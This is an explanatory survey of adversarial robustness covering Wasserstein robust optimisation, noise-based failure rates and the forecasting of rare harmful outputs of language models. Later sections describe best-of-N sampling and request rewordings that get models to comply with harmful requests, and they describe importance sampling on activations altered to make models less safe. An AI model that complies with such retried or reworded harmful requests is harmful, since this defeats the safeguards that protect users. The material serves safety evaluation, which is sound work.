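Distributionally robust optimisation protects a model against changes to the data distribution as a whole. It chooses the model h that minimises

max over Q within r of the sample of [ E over (x, y) from Q of ℓ(h(x), y) ].

Here Q is a distribution, and r is the radius of a ball around the training sample. The ball is usually defined by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. For a sample with the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, moving the 6 to 10 gives an average movement of 1, and so does moving all four values by 1. An adversary who may choose any Q in the ball is at least as powerful as one who may move every input by up to r, because it may also move a few inputs farther than r if it moves the others less.

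For some simple models, the maximum has an exact formula. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved one for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, when the adversary cannot change labels. The maximum equals the average loss on the sample plus r times the size of the weight vector. When inputs move in ℓ∞ distance, this size is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' attacker can shift a linear score by the same sum per unit of ε. Statisticians have long added a multiple of the weight vector's size to the loss to prevent overfitting, so choosing r means choosing the strength of that penalty.

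An obvious choice is a radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with 95% probability. The maximum loss in the ball then bounds the model's true average loss from above with the same confidence. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) gives the standard formula for this radius, which shrinks like n^(−1/k) for k-dimensional data with k ≥ 2.

The rate is slow because sample points cover high-dimensional space sparsely. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Balls of radius t around n sample points fill a volume of at most n(2t)ᵏ, so to fill half the cube, t must be at least (1/2)(1/(2n))^(1/k). With n = 10,000 and k = 10, this is more than 0.18, so at least half of the true distribution's mass would have to move more than 0.18 to reach any sample point. Halving the radius in ten dimensions takes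 about 1,000 times as much data.

Blanchet and colleagues ask for less. They choose the smallest radius at which, with 95% confidence, the ball contains some distribution whose best model is also the best model for the true distribution. That other distribution may differ from the true one in every other respect. For a fixed number of dimensions, this radius shrinks like n^(−1/2). (Some of their formulas use squared distances, for which the corresponding rate is 1/n.)

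Estimating an average shows why, because the ball only needs to contain a distribution with the true mean. Shifting every sample point by the gap between the sample mean and the true mean produces such a distribution, at a distance of exactly that gap. For a single number with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is below 1.96/√n with 95% probability, or about 0.02 for n = 10,000. For ten independent normally distributed numbers, the corresponding figure is 0.043. Adding dimensions increases the constant, but the gap still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

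The table compares the two rates, ignoring constants.

| Sample size n | True distribution, k = 10 | True distribution, k = 3,072 | Best model, any fixed k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.997 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.001 |

At the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, the radius needed for the ball to contain the true distribution hardly shrinks as the sample grows. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) calls this way of choosing the radius pessimistic because it ignores the loss function. A ball that contains the true distribution gives a valid bound for every loss, but the designer needs a bound for only one.

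The smaller ball gives a narrower guarantee. It usually does not contain the true distribution, so the maximum loss over the ball may be lower than the chosen model's true loss. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for linear and logistic regression, the smallest achievable maximum loss is within about 1/√n of the lowest possible true loss, with a chosen confidence. Their argument relies on describing the minimum of the loss with a simple equation. A deep network's loss usually has many minima, so the idea of one correct set of weights does not easily apply.

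Guo uses one model to predict the distribution at the centre of the ball and another to predict the radius. The radius is then corrected by conformal calibration, which checks the predicted radii on separate cases and enlarges them until the balls cover the required share of cases. In experiments on inventory and investment problems, the calibrated balls were more reliable, but they were not consistently smaller and did not consistently lead to better decisions. The coverage guarantee requires future cases to resemble the calibration cases, which is doubtful for financial data that change over time.

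### Cross-validation

Many practitioners choose the radius by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four of them with each candidate radius, measure the loss on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They choose the radius with the lowest average loss. Blanchet and colleagues found that their formula performed about as well in linear regression, without the repeated training.

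Ordinary cross-validation may select a robustness radius of zero, because it measures the loss on unaltered inputs. It would do so on CIFAR-10, where standard training has the highest accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Measuring the loss under attack instead requires a test radius, so the designer still has to decide how strong an attacker to assume. In Ding and colleagues' results, a model trained with PGD at 8/255 is more accurate than one trained at 16/255 when the test radius is 4/255 (67.73% to 57.99%), but less accurate when the test radius is 12/255 (26.63% to 33.64%). The choice of attack also matters, because a weak attack can miss a model's flaws.

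The winning score also tends to be too high. Suppose 20 candidate radii all give a true accuracy of 90%, and each is scored on 1,000 test inputs. If the errors in the scores are independent, the highest score will be about 91.8% on average. Scoring the chosen radius on a fresh test set removes this bias. Random splits cause a similar problem when the data contain near-duplicates or examples recorded close together in time, because the model then trains on inputs that are almost the same as the test inputs.

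### The attacker's radius

The strongest objection to all these methods is that a radius fitted to data does not reflect what an attacker can do. In the example with three points, the data suggest a radius of 0.5 around A, but an attacker who can shift inputs by 1 can go beyond it. The abstention threshold that Balcan and colleagues tuned on data has the same weakness, since its robust error is valid only for an adversary limited to random directions.

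The objection is weaker when a perturbation changes what an input shows. Balaji and colleagues found that many pictures with small learned radii were ambiguous, and that perturbations of 16/255 made them look like another class. A classifier may be right to change its answer in such cases. But distances between classes reveal where these cases occur only if the distance measure reflects differences in meaning, and pixel distances do so poorly.

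The Wasserstein radius that Blanchet and colleagues recommend corrects for the error of learning from a finite sample, so it should shrink as the sample grows. Going from 10,000 to a million examples cuts it by a factor of ten, but an attacker who uploads an altered image can change the pixels just as much as before. To defend against such attacks, the designer has to estimate the radius from what attackers can do, such as how many pixels they control or how large a sticker they could put on a street sign without anyone removing it.

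## What a low failure rate leaves to an attacker

Like a radius fitted to data, a low failure rate under random noise doesn't measure what an attacker can do. If one classifier errs on one noisy copy in a hundred and another on one in a million, the second classifier's nearest error may be only twice as far away, and an attacker who can search will aim directly for that error.

### How far away is the nearest error?

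Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly but errs with probability p on copies with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the decision boundary near the picture is flat, the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of

−σΦ⁻¹(p),

which is the radius that randomised smoothing would certify from the same error rate, however many pixels the picture has.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that an error is 0.23 away when σ = 0.1 and p = 1%. For a picture with three pixel values, typical noise has a length of only 0.17, so the error is farther away than most noisy copies. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so typical noise has a length of 5.5, about 24 times the distance to the error. The table extends the CIFAR-10 example to other failure probabilities.

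| Failure probability p | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Cutting the failure rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Increasing that distance to 5.5 would require a failure probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

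Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to bound the distance to an error for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier errs on a share p of the noisy copies, with p below 1/2, at least half of the copies lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, because no other shape with the same error rate puts the typical noisy copy farther from an error.

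The inequality applies to noisy copies, though, and the original picture can be much farther from an error. Suppose a classifier is right within a distance of 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 picture and wrong everywhere else. At σ = 0.1, it errs on about 1% of noisy copies, and a typical copy is 0.17 from an error, but the original is 5.71 from one. So a low error rate under noise implies an adversarial example near the original only if the decision boundaries of real networks are fairly flat.

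### Measurements on real networks

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) tested how flat a network's decision boundary is. They compared the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer with the shortest one confined to a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. If the boundary is flat, the second should be about √(n/m) times as long as the first, and they proved that roughly the same holds if the boundary curves only slightly.

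They measured four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, using subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions. The average ratio was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. An attacker who can search only a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the shortest one, but even the longer perturbation may be hard to see. For noise in a single random direction, the factor is √n, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum model.

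Ford and colleagues checked their formula more directly. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction for most pictures. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. PGD can miss closer errors, so these distances are upper bounds.

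Noise with a typical length of 31 made an ImageNet network misclassify one photograph of a panda as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, an attack found an error at 0.024.

The main exception was the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, which resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

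Later work mostly supports the link. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) derived the √n relation for both kinds of noise in linear classifiers and found that it accurately predicted the robustness of deep image networks. Kindermans and Staats (2022) are more critical in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They trained networks on an artificial image task with practically unlimited data. Ordinary test errors were close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the pictures hard, but adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere, so adversarial examples are not just ordinary mistakes that an attacker finds sooner. However, training on Gaussian noise removed most of the adversarial errors, as Ford and colleagues' argument suggests it would.

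Because of this link, accuracy in Gaussian noise is also a quick test for false defences. Ford and colleagues measured several published ImageNet defences that had only made their flaws harder for gradient-based attacks to find, and none improved accuracy in noise. Passing the test proves little, because the noise-trained networks in PRBench did well in noise and still had zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

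### Repeated attempts

An attacker who cannot search can still try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker who makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes three million has a 95% chance. A million attempts produce one success on average, but 37% of such series contain none and 26% contain two or more.

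Real attempts are seldom independent, and the dependence can help either the attacker or the defender. If a classifier uses no randomness, sending it the same picture a million times is no more effective than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can do far better than the formula implies. For example, Webb and colleagues' multilevel splitting finds rare failures in far fewer runs than random sampling, and an attacker who can see the model's scores could use the same method.

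Success rates may also differ from target to target. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who repeatedly try to make a language model comply with harmful requests. They assume that the success rate per attempt varies across requests according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The share of requests that the model still refuses after N attempts then shrinks like N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have success rates near zero. If all requests had the same success rate, this share would shrink exponentially.

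If an attacker's success rate averages 9.1% per attempt and is the same for every request, 100 attempts will all fail on only 0.007% of requests. If the rate instead varies across requests according to the beta distribution from one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, which has the same average and α = 0.4, 100 attempts will all fail on 26% of requests, and 1,000 attempts will all fail on 11%. With this variation, the attacker fails repeatedly on the hardest requests but succeeds almost immediately on the easiest ones.

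Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of 159 requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Across three attack methods, two models and two automated judges, their average error was 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts gave an average error of 12.04 points, because the formula predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. They also found that one attack method was less successful than another on a single attempt but more successful with 15, so a ranking based on single attempts may not hold when an attacker can retry.

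### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Even without an attacker, rare failures occur regularly when a system handles enough queries. At two billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a billion produces an average of two failures a day. A safety test with a few thousand queries would almost certainly find none.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

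Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if the behaviour never occurs during the test. Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which suggests that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of queries.

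For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten. The forecast is 10^(−4.5) for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 10^(−3.4), or one in 2,400, for the worst of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

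In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured the probability of one specific harmful answer to each query, because a single run of the model is enough to compute it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, their method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the simpler method did so in 72%.

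Since so many forecasts were close, an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude means that some missed by a very wide margin. The method also assumes that queries in use resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but real use often exceeds a test by a far larger factor.

Forecasting real harmful behaviour requires estimating the probability of any harmful answer, not just a specific one, and doing this by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives harmful answers half the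 time, and each is 5,000 times as likely as in the original, the estimated risk is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how this can fail. If the altered model rarely produces some harmful answers that the original produces more often, most samples miss them and the estimate is too low. When one does appear, its weight is so large that it can dominate the estimate.

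A precise estimate for one wording may also be a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. A user could find that rewording by accident. Forecasts for a whole population of wordings worked better, with estimates from 30% of the rewordings serving as good predictors of the worst cases among the other 70%.

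*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes AI agents, rather than changing the forecast, so that a small test set predicts their worst behaviour in use more accurately. It also warns that importance sampling and multilevel splitting are designed to cause many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a small language model will produce a particular rare token (a word or part of one) when the input is random and the model always picks its most likely next token. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have found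 no cases of the rare token.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both estimate the probability that a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favored them. Activation extrapolation needs no such inputs. Its best version records the model's final internal state on random inputs, splits each state into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns n inputs into n² artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

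Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation promising because it could work where searching for a failing input is infeasible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a secure hash function produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton also propose training a model to lower its estimated failure probability. This amounts to adversarial training when the estimate comes from importance sampling, but with activation extrapolation it might reduce failures that no search has found.

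In 2026, Parulekar and Liu tested these methods again in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and so estimated zero, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. They adapted multilevel splitting to the model's internal states, which gave less biased estimates. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, their method was the most accurate on two of three models and practically tied on the third. Activation extrapolation did better if underestimates are much worse, because its errors tend to be overestimates.

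*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples whole texts with rare properties instead of single tokens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates average outputs, including the probabilities of rare events, directly from a network's weights, without sampling. The method is more efficient than random sampling, but only for simple, wide, untrained networks with random weights.

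All these probabilities depend on the chosen distribution of inputs or answers. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. But a failure probability of 10⁻¹² under that distribution still means that a failing input exists, and an attacker who can choose the input could use it.

### Attackers who do not need small changes

The case against relying on failure rates does not automatically favour the usual worst-case guarantees. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes tiny. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

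- a given input with a change that nobody could notice
- a given input with any change that preserves its content
- any input that does not look suspicious
- any input that carries certain content, such as an advertisement
- any input at all

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found realistic examples of every kind of attack it considered except the unnoticeable change. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers will put up with it. Spammers design their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which is easier than computing a subtle perturbation and works in any light, though the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

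A certificate for a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 radius covers none of these attacks. Training for such a radius can make a model handle other changes worse. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, severe loss of contrast cut accuracy to 85.7% for an ordinary network and to 55.3% for an adversarially trained one.

This is a strong objection to small-radius guarantees, but it does not make a low failure rate safer. An attacker who can submit any input can also submit any small perturbation, so removing the radius limit only gives the attacker more inputs to search. The claim that nobody needs unnoticeable changes is also outdated. People now ask AI systems about pictures they can see themselves, so an attacker who wants the system to mislead them has good reason to make changes they won't notice. In 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues attacked commercial systems and showed that small perturbations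 can still mislead users this way.

### Access, attempts and the cost of a failure

Access matters most, because it determines whether an attacker can search for errors at all. An attacker who can only retry blindly will succeed at about the failure rate. With control of every pixel and a copy of the model, an attacker can compute the nearest input that the model gets wrong, without the defender seeing any failed attempts. What matters then is how far away that input is, and it hardly matters how likely noise is to produce it. If the attacker can also replace the whole input, the distance from an ordinary picture stops mattering too.

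The number of attempts matters most when the attacker is blind. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, ten attempts have about a 0.001% chance of succeeding at least once, so a limit on attempts can make a modest failure rate acceptable. It also helps if the defender can respond between attempts. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if attackers have to settle on a method before the defender responds, the defender can collect examples of it and train a model on them.

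The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. A spam filter that misses one message in 1,000 is still useful. But if a single failure would be catastrophic and the model will face a billion independent inputs, keeping the total risk below 1% requires a failure rate of at most one in 100 billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by simple random sampling would take about 300 billion tests without a failure, and the result would hold only for inputs drawn from the tested distribution.

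The attacker's costs also matter. Gilmer and colleagues note that an imperfect malware detector can still be worthwhile if it relies on features that are expensive for malware writers to change. A successful attack still exists, and the defender may know about it, but few attackers will find it worth the money.
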